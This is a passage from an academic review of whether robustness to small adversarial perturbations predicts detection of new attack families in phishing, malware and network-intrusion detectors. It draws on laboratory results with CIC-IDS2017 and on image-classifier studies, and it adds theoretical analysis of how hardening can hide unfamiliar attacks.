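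Much research on perturbations assumes an attacker who computes gradients, using the model's internal settings to find the small changes that would lower its score fastest. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence that criminals do this. They found no such case in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. They then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites, which are fake pages that try to steal passwords or other private data.

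In July 2022 the company's detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority differed from anything in its training data, and Apruzzese and colleagues attribute most of the failures to "natural" changes that the developers could not have predicted. They closely examined a small number of the remaining pages and found simple tricks that attackers have used for decades, but no sign of gradient-based attacks.

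A page can differ from the training data without belonging to a new attack family, so this does not establish that new families were a bigger problem for this detector than deliberate alteration. For example, a fake login page for a familiar bank could look unfamiliar because the bank had redesigned its website. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) describes this problem in two detectors that compare pages with a fixed list of brands and become less reliable when companies change their layouts or logos. The study also found that attackers could defeat logo-based detectors by leaving out the logo, an alteration that requires no knowledge of the model.

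A public contest in 2021 also showed that attackers can evade detectors without using gradients. Participants had to get phishing pages past detectors whose internals they could not see, using as few queries as possible. The first-placed team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and Apruzzese and colleagues report that both relied only on their expertise. The third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winning team submitted last, which suggests that time is an important part of an attacker's effort that query counts leave out.

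Similar arguments appear in intrusion detection. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders normally cannot see a deployed detector's gradients, and that operators do not design these systems to answer outsiders' queries. It calls simple changes made without any knowledge of the model more practical, and cites Apruzzese and colleagues on the lack of concrete evidence of gradient-based intrusions. This argument is about feasibility and includes no count of actual attacks.

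The lack of evidence for gradient-based attacks also does not prove that they never happen, because an altered page may carry no trace of how the attacker chose the alteration. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove whether such attacks happen. Even if attackers only guess, their changes are still perturbations, so defenders have reason to harden detectors against them. The phishing evidence is mainly useful for deciding which changes to include when training a detector to resist perturbations. For example, removing a logo may matter more than optimally adjusting pixels.

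### Misses that leave no record

The company knew about the 9,000 phishing pages because its detector had been uncertain about them. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes how a commercial detector of this kind compares each page with the websites of known brands. If its confidence that the page imitates one of them is high, it treats the page as phishing. If its confidence is low, it lets the page through, and if it is in between, it sends the page to a queue for human analysts. A phishing page that resembles no known brand, or that an attacker has disguised very well, can therefore reach users without an analyst seeing it. Because the queue may leave out both the most novel attacks and the most successful alterations, we can't use it to infer the proportions of new and altered attacks among all missed pages.

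Malware collections have a similar gap. The EMBER2024 labels depend on antivirus products, so malware that every product kept missing could be labeled harmless. If a new classifier correctly flagged such a file, the detection would count as a false alarm. The challenge set contains only malware that antivirus products eventually learned to detect, and malware that stays hidden for longer may be of a different kind.

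User reports can reveal some attacks that every automated filter missed. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied reported emails from five companies over ten months, all of which had passed every security layer in place. Because recipients had to notice and report these emails for the researchers to study them, more convincing emails are less likely to enter such a collection. In an experiment with 126 people, Draganovic and colleagues found that some of the pages that had evaded the commercial detector also deceived most participants, including IT experts.

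If analysts discover new and altered attacks at different rates, their records can be wrong about which kind the detector misses more often. Suppose a detector misses 1,000 disguised files from a known family, Tallow, and 2,000 files from a new family, Quern. Because analysts already know Tallow's code, they eventually identify 60% of its missed files but only 10% of Quern's. Their records then contain 600 Tallow files and 200 Quern files, so altered attacks appear three times as common as new ones among the misses when they were actually half as common. The bias could run the other way if the new family did something conspicuous, such as encrypting documents, while the old one stole data quietly.

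Records of discovered misses can still show that an attack method works against a deployed detector, and they give a minimum number of successful attacks. To estimate the true proportions of new families and altered old ones, analysts would have to examine a random sample of items the detector passed as harmless. The sample would have to be large because few of these items are attacks. If one passed file in 10,000 were malicious, analysts would have to examine about a million files to find 100 misses. They could use a drift detector to find unfamiliar files and examine those first, but the sample would then no longer be random and would favour new families over malware that closely resembles harmless software.

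## Does a high robustness score predict detection of unseen attack families?

Records of attacks missed in live use are incomplete, but in the laboratory a researcher knows about every attack that gets through. Zaro ran laboratory tests of how well detectors caught altered versions of known attacks and attacks from new families, having found no earlier study that measured both on the same detectors. Four network-intrusion detectors caught more than 90% of the altered attacks. When Zaro withheld whole attack families from training, the same four designs caught on average only 23% to 76% of the withheld attacks.

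Zaro originally planned to use altered and blended attacks as a substitute for new ones, since real examples of new attacks are scarce, and added withheld families only to check the substitute. The substitute failed this check, and the mismatch between the two became the subject of the study.

### How Zaro tested the detectors

CIC-IDS2017 is a public collection of flows, or records of individual connections, from five days of traffic on a test network where researchers staged attacks among ordinary activity. Zaro used a release in which other researchers had corrected errors in the flows and labels, then removed duplicates so that no test flow was an exact copy of a training flow. That left about 1.7 million flows with 82 features each. The six attack families ranged from 171,634 flows for denial of service to 104 for attacks on web applications.

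Two of the detectors combine many decision trees. A random forest averages the predictions of separately trained trees, while XGBoost builds its trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The other two are neural networks. The 1D-CNN passes small filters along the list of features, and the FT-Transformer weighs each feature in relation to the others. Zaro set every threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate and repeated the experiment with five random seeds, which determine choices such as which flows go into training.

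An attacker controls what its own machine sends and when, but not how the victim's machine replies. Zaro therefore allowed changes to only 42 of the 82 features, such as the sizes and timing of outgoing packets. A budget $\epsilon$ limited each change. If $x$ is the original value of a feature, $x'$ the altered value and $\sigma$ the feature's standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, then for ordinary positive values

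$$(1+x)\,e^{-\epsilon\sigma}\ \le\ 1+x'\ \le\ (1+x)\,e^{\epsilon\sigma}$$

At $\epsilon=0.2$, the factor $e^{\epsilon\sigma}$ is about 1.9 for the median feature, so an attacker who sent 1,000 bytes could change the byte count to anything from about 530 to 1,900.

Zaro ran several attacks within these limits. Some followed the gradients of a neural network. Another changed one feature at a time and kept each change that lowered the detector's score. Another, designed for the tree models, tried values on either side of the points where the trees branch. The robustness score is the lowest detection rate under any of these attacks with a budget of at most 0.2.

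For the tree models, Zaro could also check whether the attacks had missed a weakness. A tree model's score changes only when a feature crosses a branching point, so the permitted changes fall into a finite number of regions, each with a constant score. Zaro wrote the search over these regions as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem that a solver can answer exactly. For each flow, the solver looks for a region where the flow would pass or a proof that none exists.

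At $\epsilon=0.2$, the solver certified at least 99.8% of the sampled flows for the random forest and practically all of them for XGBoost. At $\epsilon=0.5$, where a typical feature can change fivefold, it certified at least 98.8% for the random forest and 99.3% for XGBoost. Zaro suggests that the trees may rely on features the attacker could not change, such as the victim's replies, but does not test this. The neural networks have no such proof, so stronger attacks might lower their scores.

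### Detection of the withheld families

To test detection of unseen attack families, Zaro withheld one family at a time, retrained each detector on the remaining five, and reset its threshold on the same harmless flows. The table gives the percentage of attack flows detected, averaged over the five seeds.

| | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks, unaltered | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
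| Known attacks, worst case after alteration | 99.7 | 99.7 | 90.9 | 94.6 |
| **Withheld families, mean** | **76.2** | **40.2** | **25.8** | **22.8** |
| Denial of service | 98.8 | 97.9 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Distributed denial of service | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Port scanning | 48.1 | 9.7 | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Password guessing | 57.3 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| Botnet traffic | 94.0 | 20.6 | 28.5 | 17.6 |
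| Web attacks | 58.8 | 8.7 | 16.3 | 6.2 |

The individual results vary widely around the means. For example, the resemblance between ordinary and distributed denial-of-service attacks seems to have helped the neural networks detect distributed attacks after training on ordinary ones, but not the reverse. After training on the distributed attacks, they missed about 96% of the ordinary ones, while the tree models caught almost all of them.

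Results for the same family also varied with the seed. The FT-Transformer caught 88.2% of botnet flows with one seed and none with the other four. The random forest caught more than 80% of port scans with two seeds and about a quarter with the other three. Zaro draws no conclusions about botnets or web attacks because each botnet test had only 221 flows and each web-attack test only 32. But port scanning had 2,309 test flows, so a small sample cannot explain why its results varied so much. The choice of training examples from the old families can affect whether a detector catches a new one.

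Blended attacks were also a poor substitute for new ones. Zaro mixed the features of flows from two known families, and the detectors caught 70.6% to 94.8% of these blended attacks. The FT-Transformer, for example, caught 70.6% of them but only 22.8% of the withheld attacks.

### Does robustness at least rank the detectors correctly?

A robustness score that overstates detection of new families could still be useful if the more robust detectors were also better at detecting them. Zaro compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, and found a correlation of 0.60. Five of the 24 possible rankings of four detectors would give a correlation at least that high, so the probability of such a result by chance is 5/24, or 0.21.

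The tree models scored higher than the neural networks on both measures, but robustness did not predict which model in each pair would detect more new attacks. The two tree models had almost identical robustness scores, yet the random forest caught nearly twice as large a share of the withheld attacks as XGBoost. Between the neural networks, the FT-Transformer was more robust but slightly worse on new families. The correlation also depends on the near tie between the tree models, and would have been 0.80 if the random forest had been a fraction of a point more robust than XGBoost rather than slightly less. Four detectors are too few to establish a relationship or rule one out, because even identical rankings would occur by chance with probability 1/24, or about 0.04.

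The gap between the two scores also depends on how much the attacker may change. When Zaro raised the budget from 0.2 to 0.5, the 1D-CNN's detection of altered attacks fell to 18.7%, below its 25.8% on withheld families, so a robustness score at the larger budget would have understated its detection of new families. Zaro considered the larger budget unrealistic and used it only as a stress test. Still, the gap of 65 percentage points was measured with one set of changes and one set of families, and a different choice could shrink or reverse it.

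### Checks on the gap

With the smaller budget, the gap appeared under every variation Zaro tried. The figures below are the percentage points by which robustness exceeded mean detection of withheld families. A dash means Zaro did not run the test on that detector.

| Variation | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 23.5 | 59.5 | 65.0 | 71.8 |
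| Robustness also averaged by family | 23.4 | 59.2 | 58.9 | 65.6 |
| Four largest families only | 23.6 | 46.7 | 63.3 | 66.3 |
| Families weighted by test flows | 14.5 | 29.6 | 53.8 | 57.5 |
| Later flows used for testing | 28.9 | 61.0 | 62.1 | – |
| Altered flows made consistent | 23.6 | 59.5 | 68.5 | 70.4 |
| Second dataset | 16.5 | 28.1 | 67.9 | – |

Results from the second dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, suggest that a detection rate for one attack family may carry over poorly between datasets. XGBoost caught 4% of withheld password-guessing flows in the first dataset and 100% in the second. Its mean detection of withheld families rose from 40.2% to 71.0%, while its robustness score barely changed. Zaro used only three seeds for this test, but the gap was positive for each seed and detector.

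Zaro also tested whether other kinds of detector could detect the withheld families more easily. Two anomaly detectors, trained only on harmless traffic, flagged whatever looked unusual. An isolation forest caught 10.5% of the attacks on average, and an autoencoder caught 4.6%. Harmless traffic includes many odd flows, and to be flagged at a 1% false-positive rate, an attack must look more unusual than almost all of them.

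Open-set rejection worked slightly better. Zaro retrained the tree models to predict the attack family and had them raise an alarm when the most likely label was an attack family or when confidence that the flow was harmless was low. Mean detection fell to 67.0% for the random forest and rose to 52.7% for XGBoost. Nearly all of XGBoost's gain came from the small botnet family.

The gap in the main experiment may be inflated because Zaro assigned individual flows to training or testing at random, so flows from one attack session could appear in both. This overlap makes known attacks and their altered copies easier to detect, but doesn't help with families absent from training. Testing on later flows reduces the overlap but doesn't eliminate it, because the cutoff can still fall within a session.

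Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, used the same corrected data but withheld one entire attack campaign at a time, or a whole day where the records did not identify campaigns. XGBoost caught 91.2% of attacks with trees three levels deep and 76.7% with trees ten levels deep, with a similar number of false alarms. Most of the attack flows belonged to categories with several campaigns, so the detector had usually trained on other attacks of the same kind. A split by session might therefore lower Zaro's robustness scores and narrow the gap. Campos also found, without fixing the false-positive rate, that XGBoost caught more attacks than a random forest at every tree depth, whereas the random forest did better in Zaro's test on withheld families.

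### Other tests with withheld attacks

Earlier work had reported more encouraging results for new-family detection. Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues (2021), in *From Zero-Shot Machine Learning to Zero-Day Attack Detection*, withheld each of nine attack classes in UNSW-NB15, another collection of staged network traffic. A neural network detected 85.5% of the withheld attacks on average and a random forest 80.7%. With a different set of features from the same traffic, the averages rose to 92.5% and 87.4%.

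The main exception was fuzzers, which send a program random or malformed input to make it fail. The neural network detected 20% of them and the random forest 15%. With the second feature set, these figures rose to 76% and 51%. How much a new attack differs from the training data therefore depends partly on what the features record, and a defender may be able to improve detection by changing the features without changing the training method.

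The low figures for fuzzers also partly reflect a stricter operating point. In most runs the random forest raised false alarms on about 0.36% of harmless flows, but with fuzzers withheld the rate fell to 0.06%. Sarhan and colleagues did not reset the thresholds to equalise these rates. At the usual false-alarm rate, the random forest would probably have caught more fuzzers, though the published figures do not show how many.

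To explain why some classes were harder to detect, Sarhan and colleagues measured how much each feature's distribution differed between the training data without a class and the test data with it. They used the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. The average distance was about 0.2 for most classes, 0.5 for fuzzers, and 1.0 for a class called Generic, which had the largest distance. Yet the neural network caught 96% of Generic attacks. An attack can differ greatly from known attacks and still be detected at a high rate, as long as it does not resemble harmless traffic. The distance also depends on the size of the withheld class, and Generic made up about two-thirds of all attack flows.

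Two recent studies got very different results on similar attacks. In *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), no model caught any of 157 withheld botnet flows from CIC-IDS2017, whereas Zaro's random forest caught 94%. The studies used different thresholds, features and training families, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

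Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection*, obtained much better results with a detector that trains on harmless traffic and known attacks but models only the harmless traffic. It treats anything far from the centre of that model as suspicious. The attacks withheld from training were Heartbleed, which exploits a flaw in encryption software, and SQL injection, which slips commands to a database through a website. The detector could catch 95% of either while raising false alarms on less than 1% of harmless flows. An ordinary neural network ranked SQL injection well but scored most harmless flows as more suspicious than Heartbleed. Both withheld classes contain very few examples, and Wilkie and colleagues did not test altered attacks, but the result suggests that detectors can do better than Zaro's simple alternatives.

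### No hardened detectors in the comparison

The most important limit of Zaro's study is that none of the four detectors had undergone adversarial training. The study therefore tests whether robustness predicts detection of new families, but not whether hardening reduces that detection. A wider gap between the two scores after hardening would not by itself be evidence of harm. If hardening raised the 1D-CNN's robustness from 90.9% to 98% and left its detection of withheld families at 25.8%, the gap would grow by about seven points even though neither score had fallen. The gap would still grow if detection of withheld families also rose to 30%.

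Why a model is robust may matter too. If Zaro's tree models resist alteration because they rely on features an attacker can't control, their scores are weak evidence about a model that has learned to resist changes to features the attacker can control. Zaro describes the effect of adversarial training on the gap as an open question.

### Image classifiers

Research on photographs does include hardened models. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 image classifiers under 213 test conditions. Of these classifiers, 86 used a method meant to improve robustness, such as adversarial training. The researchers tested whether classifiers that better resisted artificial changes, such as adversarial perturbations or added blur, also performed better on new, unmodified photographs.

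More accurate models tend to do better on both old and new photographs, so Taori and colleagues first removed the effect of ordinary accuracy. Let $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ be the accuracy of model $f$ on the standard test and $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ its accuracy on the new photographs. From models without robustness measures, they estimated $\beta$, the accuracy on new photographs that one would expect from a given standard accuracy. The effective robustness of a model is what it achieves beyond that:

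$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

For example, if models with 76% standard accuracy usually reach 64% on the new photographs, one that reaches 66% has an effective robustness of two percentage points. Zaro's comparison doesn't need this correction because all four detectors caught at least 99.9% of unaltered known attacks.

On ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected to replicate the standard ImageNet test set, effective robustness had a correlation of −0.05 with resistance to adversarial attacks and 0.24 with resistance to artificial corruptions such as blur and noise. On three other sets of new photographs, the correlations for adversarial attacks ranged from −0.26 to 0.36. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) likewise found that adversarial accuracy added little or no information about performance on new data once ordinary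 accuracy was known.

Taori and colleagues found some exceptions. On neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models were more accurate than their ordinary accuracy predicted, by an average of 6.7 points on one collection and 4.9 on another. These frames differ only slightly, much like the perturbations in training. But hardened versions of ResNet-50, a common image model, were on average less accurate on the frames than the unhardened version, so the added stability did not make up for the loss of general accuracy. On a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects, one adversarially trained model was 22.7 points more accurate than predicted and 5.7 points more accurate than its unhardened counterpart.

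Resistance to artificial corruptions may be more informative than resistance to adversarial attacks. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested models that label every part of a street scene. Scores under artificial corruptions correlated at 0.76 with scores in real bad weather and darkness, although the match was weak for fog and night. These were raw scores, however, so the correlation may partly reflect better models scoring higher in all conditions.

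All these image tests use new pictures of familiar kinds of object. This is more like drift within known malware families than the arrival of a new family, so the tests support Zaro's finding only by analogy. The relationship may also vary with the data. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) argues from theory that adversarial perturbations can either reduce or improve a model's performance on shifted data, depending on how clearly the features separate the classes and how strongly the training data link the correct label to features only incidentally related to it.

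## Why might resistance to small changes hide new kinds of attack?

Hardening keeps a classifier's output the same when its input changes in certain ways. This could hide new attacks if some of those changes turn a harmless item into a malicious one, if the classifier learns to rely on features that merely accompany known attacks, or if familiar and unfamiliar inputs become harder to tell apart. These explanations all come from research on images. How far they apply to security depends on which samples the defender protects, which features an attacker can change and what the system does with unfamiliar inputs.

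### Small changes that alter the true class

Most research on evasion concerns changes that fool a model without altering what the item is. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) covers the opposite case, in which a small change alters an image's true class but not the model's output. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5 for human readers, but overly robust models still classify it as a 3.

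Let $\mathcal{O}(x)$ be the class that people assign to input $x$, and let $\|\Delta\|$ be the size of a change. Leaving aside changes that make the image unrecognisable, the smallest change that gives $x$ a different true class has size

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|\Delta\|:\ \mathcal{O}(x+\Delta)\neq\mathcal{O}(x)\}$$

Suppose a classifier is correct on $x$ and gives the same output for every change to $x$ of size up to $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the distance from $x$ to the nearest input of a different class, the classifier must be wrong about that input. A smaller $\varepsilon$ avoids this error, but the classifier may then misclassify inputs further away that still have the same true class as $x$.

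For photographs, no single radius avoids both errors. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, which changed the pixels by the same total amount as random noise that people barely notice. A better measure of distance would always place items of the same class closer together than items of different classes. Building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because it would let anyone classify every input correctly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

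The team tested the idea on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. For each of 100 images, a program looked for the nearest image of a different digit and moved the original towards it, changing no pixel by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One researcher also edited 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and they saw a different digit from the original in 37% of the automatically changed images and 88% of the hand-edited ones.

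A mathematical proof showed that one of the classifiers would keep the correct label on at least 87% of test images under any change of this size. The classifier kept the original label on 96% of the automated examples, but its output matched the human labels on only 63% of them and 12% of the hand-edited ones. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed the same output even where the true class had changed.

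Training models to resist small changes (hardening) made them worse at detecting when a change had turned one digit into another. On images that people now read as a different digit, an unhardened model agreed with them 51% of the time, and a hardened model agreed 8% of the time. Agreement fell as the training radius, the size of change a model was trained to resist, grew. Even a model trained with a radius of 0.2 did worse than an unhardened one on changes of 0.3 or more, although it would not be expected to resist ordinary attacks that large.

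Later results are mixed. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) found that ordinary adversarial training again produced no model that resisted both kinds of example. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) used hardened models to find small changes that alter the category people see in an image, so the problem extends beyond handwritten digits. However, *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) generated images that a network treats as equivalent and found that people recognised those from a hardened network more easily than those from a standard one. Moderate hardening may therefore bring the changes a model ignores closer to those that people ignore.

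### A new attack within the radius

The same reasoning gives a simple case in which robustness guarantees a missed attack. Let $h$ be a harmless file that the detector $f$ classifies correctly, and let $q$ be a new malicious file whose features differ from those of $h$ by at most $\varepsilon$. If the verdict is constant within that radius of $h$, then

$$\|q-h\|\le\varepsilon\quad\Rightarrow\quad f(q)=f(h)=\text{harmless}$$

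For example, an attacker might hide a small password-stealing routine in a copy of a popular program. If the routine barely changes the file's features, a certificate of robustness around the original program would also guarantee that the detector misses the altered copy.

Robustness around a known malicious file has different consequences:

| Protected file | Nearby file | Result |
|---|---|---|
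| Harmless program | Another harmless program | Correctly passed |
| Harmless program | New malware | Missed attack |
| Known malware | New malware | Detected attack |
| Known malware | Harmless program | False alarm |

Security developers usually train detectors to withstand changes to known malware but not to harmless files, because attackers disguise malicious files as harmless ones and have little reason to do the reverse. In Mądry and colleagues' training objective, this means allowing a large set of changes to malicious samples and none to harmless ones. Such training can widen the region that the detector treats as malicious without forcing it to miss any attacks, and may even help it catch new families that resemble old ones. A monotone classifier, whose score never falls when features are added, also flags anything an attacker could make by adding features to a file it already flags.

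A wider malicious region can also include harmless files. If every allowed change leaves the malware working, the altered files used in training are correctly labeled malicious. But the detector uses only a file's features, and different programs can have nearly the same features. If Tallow's author pads the ransomware with most of the contents of a text editor, its features may resemble the editor's. Training that raises the padded file's score may then raise the editor's score too.

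Hardening could reduce detection of new families even if it doesn't lower the score of any file from them. Suppose a test includes 100,000 harmless files, and 1,000 of them score above the threshold of 0.80, a false-positive rate of 1%. After hardening, another 400 harmless files score above 0.80 because they resemble padded Tallow. To return to 1,000 false alarms, the defender has to raise the threshold, say to 0.86. A malicious file from a new family that scored 0.83 both before and after hardening is then no longer detected.

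Quern, which scored 0.30, would go undetected at either threshold, and a new family that scored 0.95 would raise an alarm at either. The damage therefore depends on how many new attacks score between the old threshold and the new one. These figures only illustrate the mechanism. To find out whether this happens in a real detector, researchers would need to record how hardening changes both the threshold and the scores of the withheld families.

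Protecting harmless files as well would limit the false alarms, but it would bring back the risk of forced misses. It is also impossible when a harmless file $h$ and a malicious file $m$ are too close together. With the same radius $\varepsilon$ around each, the detector can satisfy both requirements only if

$$\|h-m\|>2\varepsilon$$

Otherwise the point halfway between them lies within both radii and would have to be both harmless and malicious.

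The radius argument doesn't apply to a family far from all the training data. If Quern lies outside the radius of every protected file, the robustness requirement doesn't determine how the classifier labels it. The argument also can't explain why Zaro's tree models missed so many withheld port scans, because the certificates in that study covered changes to known attack flows and guaranteed only that those flows would still raise an alarm.

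### Why ordinary tests may not reveal the problem

A model that ignores important differences may still make few mistakes on ordinary test data. Tramèr and colleagues explain why, using an artificial example with two classes. One feature, $x_1$, is either $+\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$ and defines the true class. Another, $x_2$, is either $+1$ or $-1$ and has almost no connection with the class in the real world. But in the cleaned data used for training and testing, the two features nearly always have the same sign.

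An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.99 can reverse the sign of $x_1$ but not of $x_2$. A model that uses only $x_2$ is therefore very robust. If the signs agree in 95% of the cleaned data, it is also about 95% accurate, even though it ignores $x_1$, the only feature that defines the class. Testing on data cleaned in the same way would not reveal this, because the two signs rarely disagree in it.

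Malware datasets are cleaned too. In EMBER2024, for example, files flagged by only one to four antivirus products are classed as neither malicious nor benign. Removing doubtful files could strengthen accidental patterns in the rest, although the digit experiments can't show whether it does.

One remedy is to train on examples that vary in ways that should not affect their class. When Tramèr and colleagues slightly rotated and shifted the digits during adversarial training, the models agreed with people more often on the altered images. However, models trained to resist large changes still did worse than an unhardened model. For malware, a defender might vary the compiler or the installation software, as long as the program's behaviour stays the same.

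### Reliance on incidental features

Adversarial training can itself push a model towards features that merely accompany a class. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, show this with a linear model, which predicts a number by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. The true value $Y$ depends only on "core" features. "Spurious" features are correlated with the core ones but add nothing once the core features are known:

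$$Y=\langle X,\theta^{\text{opt}}\rangle+W$$

Here $X$ is the list of features, $W$ is random noise, and the best weights $\theta^{\text{opt}}$ are zero for every spurious feature. The angle brackets stand for the weighted sum.

Now let an attacker shift the features by a total of at most $\varepsilon$. If a model with weights $\theta$ has an error of $r$ before the attack, the largest squared error the attacker can cause is

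$$\big(|r|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

The quantity $\|\theta\|_q$ measures the size of the weights, and its form depends on how the attacker's changes are limited:

| Limit on the attacker | Quantity the attacker exploits |
|---|---|
| $\ell_1$: sum of all changes | Largest single weight |
| $\ell_2$: square root of the sum of squared changes | Square root of the sum of squared weights |
| $\ell_\infty$: largest change to any one feature | Sum of all weights, ignoring signs |

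Moayeri and colleagues assume that the features and the noise follow normal distributions. The average size of the error $|r|$ is then $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sigma_\theta$, where $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the mean squared error without an attack. Expanding the square and averaging gives the loss that adversarial training minimises:

$$L(\theta)=\Big(1-\frac{2}{\pi}\Big)\sigma_\theta^2+\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sigma_\theta+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\Big)^2$$

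Ordinary training minimises only $\sigma_\theta^2$, so it puts zero weight on the spurious features. Adversarial training also penalises $\|\theta\|_q$, and putting some weight on spurious features can reduce this norm.

A simplified case with one core feature and one spurious feature shows how this can happen. Suppose the two features always rise and fall together in the training data, and the value to predict equals the core feature plus noise. Every pair of weights in the next table gives the same predictions on unaltered data. The last three columns show $\|\theta\|_q$. Multiplying it by $\varepsilon$ gives the extra error an attacker can cause.

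| Scale of spurious feature | Weights (core, spurious) | $\ell_1$ attacker | $\ell_2$ attacker | $\ell_\infty$ attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Same as core | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Three times core | 0, 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| One third of core | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.5 |
| One third of core | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.2 |

Against an $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ attacker, some reliance on the spurious feature always reduces the damage, even when that feature has a small scale, because the attacker has to divide a limited perturbation between two features instead of concentrating it on one. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can change both features by the full amount, so spreading the weights does not in itself help. Relying on the spurious feature then helps only if its scale is larger than the core feature's, because a change of a given size disturbs a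 larger-scale feature proportionally less.

Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in a model with two core and three spurious features. The model relied more on the spurious features as the attacker's budget grew under the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ limits, but under the $\ell_\infty$ limit this happened only when they increased the scale of the spurious features. When they weakened the correlations between core and spurious features in the test data, a hardened model that used all the features was consistently more vulnerable to the change than one restricted to the core features.

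In a malware detector, a core feature might record that a program encrypts many documents, and a spurious one might record an installation tool that happens to be common in the malware collection. A new family that uses a different tool breaks the correlation between the two features. In the example with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, a core value of 2 and a spurious value of 0 give a prediction of 1 instead of 2. A detector could miss the new family because the missing tool lowers its score in the same way.

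The model also helps identify which limits on attackers deserve most attention. Limiting how many items an attacker can add to a file resembles an $\ell_1$ limit, which favours spurious features whatever their scale. Zaro's limit resembles $\ell_\infty$ with equal scales, because each feature could change in proportion to its own spread. Adversarial training under that limit should therefore not favour spurious features among those the attacker could change.

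Zaro's attacker could not change 40 of the features. In the linear model, weights on such features do not reduce robustness, so hardening should shift reliance towards them whether they are core or spurious. A victim's refusal to open a connection may be a direct result of port scanning and could help to detect a new scanning tool. The usual size of one server's replies could be an accident of the test network, and relying on it would not help to catch a new attack on another server. These predictions come from a linear model, and a neural network or a set of decision trees may behave differently.

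The evidence from real images broadly supports the theory. Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 hardened ImageNet models, half trained against $\ell_2$ changes and half against $\ell_\infty$ ones. In one test they replaced the background of each photograph with one from another image of the same class or with a random one. Switching from same-class to random backgrounds reduced accuracy more for nine of the ten $\ell_2$ models than for their unhardened versions, but this was true of only five of the ten $\ell_\infty$ models. For ResNet-50, the relative drop was 18.9% in the most strongly hardened $\ell_2$ version and 9.7% in the unhardened one.

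The kind of change in the test data mattered too. The hardened models' accuracy fell roughly in proportion to their lower accuracy on ordinary images when the test images had added noise or blur, but it fell further on photographs of household objects in unusual positions and surroundings. Unusual surroundings break the connection between an object and its background, while noise and blur affect both alike and leave that connection intact.

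This may help to explain some apparently opposing results from medicine. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) found that adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary test images from 88.55% to 76.08% for tissue samples and from 82.90% to 72.60% for retinal scans. On images with artificial corruptions such as noise, blur and contrast changes, it raised accuracy from 24.89% to 45.78% for tissue samples and from 27.72% to 60.90% for retinal scans. Adversarially trained models did better under corruption on four of the five datasets.

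The corrupted images still belonged to classes in the training data and could still contain incidental clues to their class. They are more like altered or evolved versions of Tallow than like Quern. Hardening could therefore make the detector better at catching altered versions of old attacks but more dependent on clues that a new family lacks.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Some systems, such as the malware drift detectors CADE and FARM, try to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Song, Sehwag and colleagues (2020), in *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning*, tested how adversarial training affects this ability. They trained an image classifier on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with and without adversarial training, then showed it images from other sources. They set each outlier detector to accept 95% of familiar images, a false-alarm rate of 5%.

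The ODIN detector flags an image if the classifier's confidence in its most likely class is low, after adjustments that widen the gap in confidence between familiar and unfamiliar images. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far the classifier's internal features for an image lie from the centre of each known class, allowing for the spread of the features. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar images that each detector failed to flag.

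| Unfamiliar images | ODIN, ordinary training | ODIN, adversarial training | Mahalanobis, ordinary training | Mahalanobis, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 24.7 | 72.8 | 7.3 | 46.0 |
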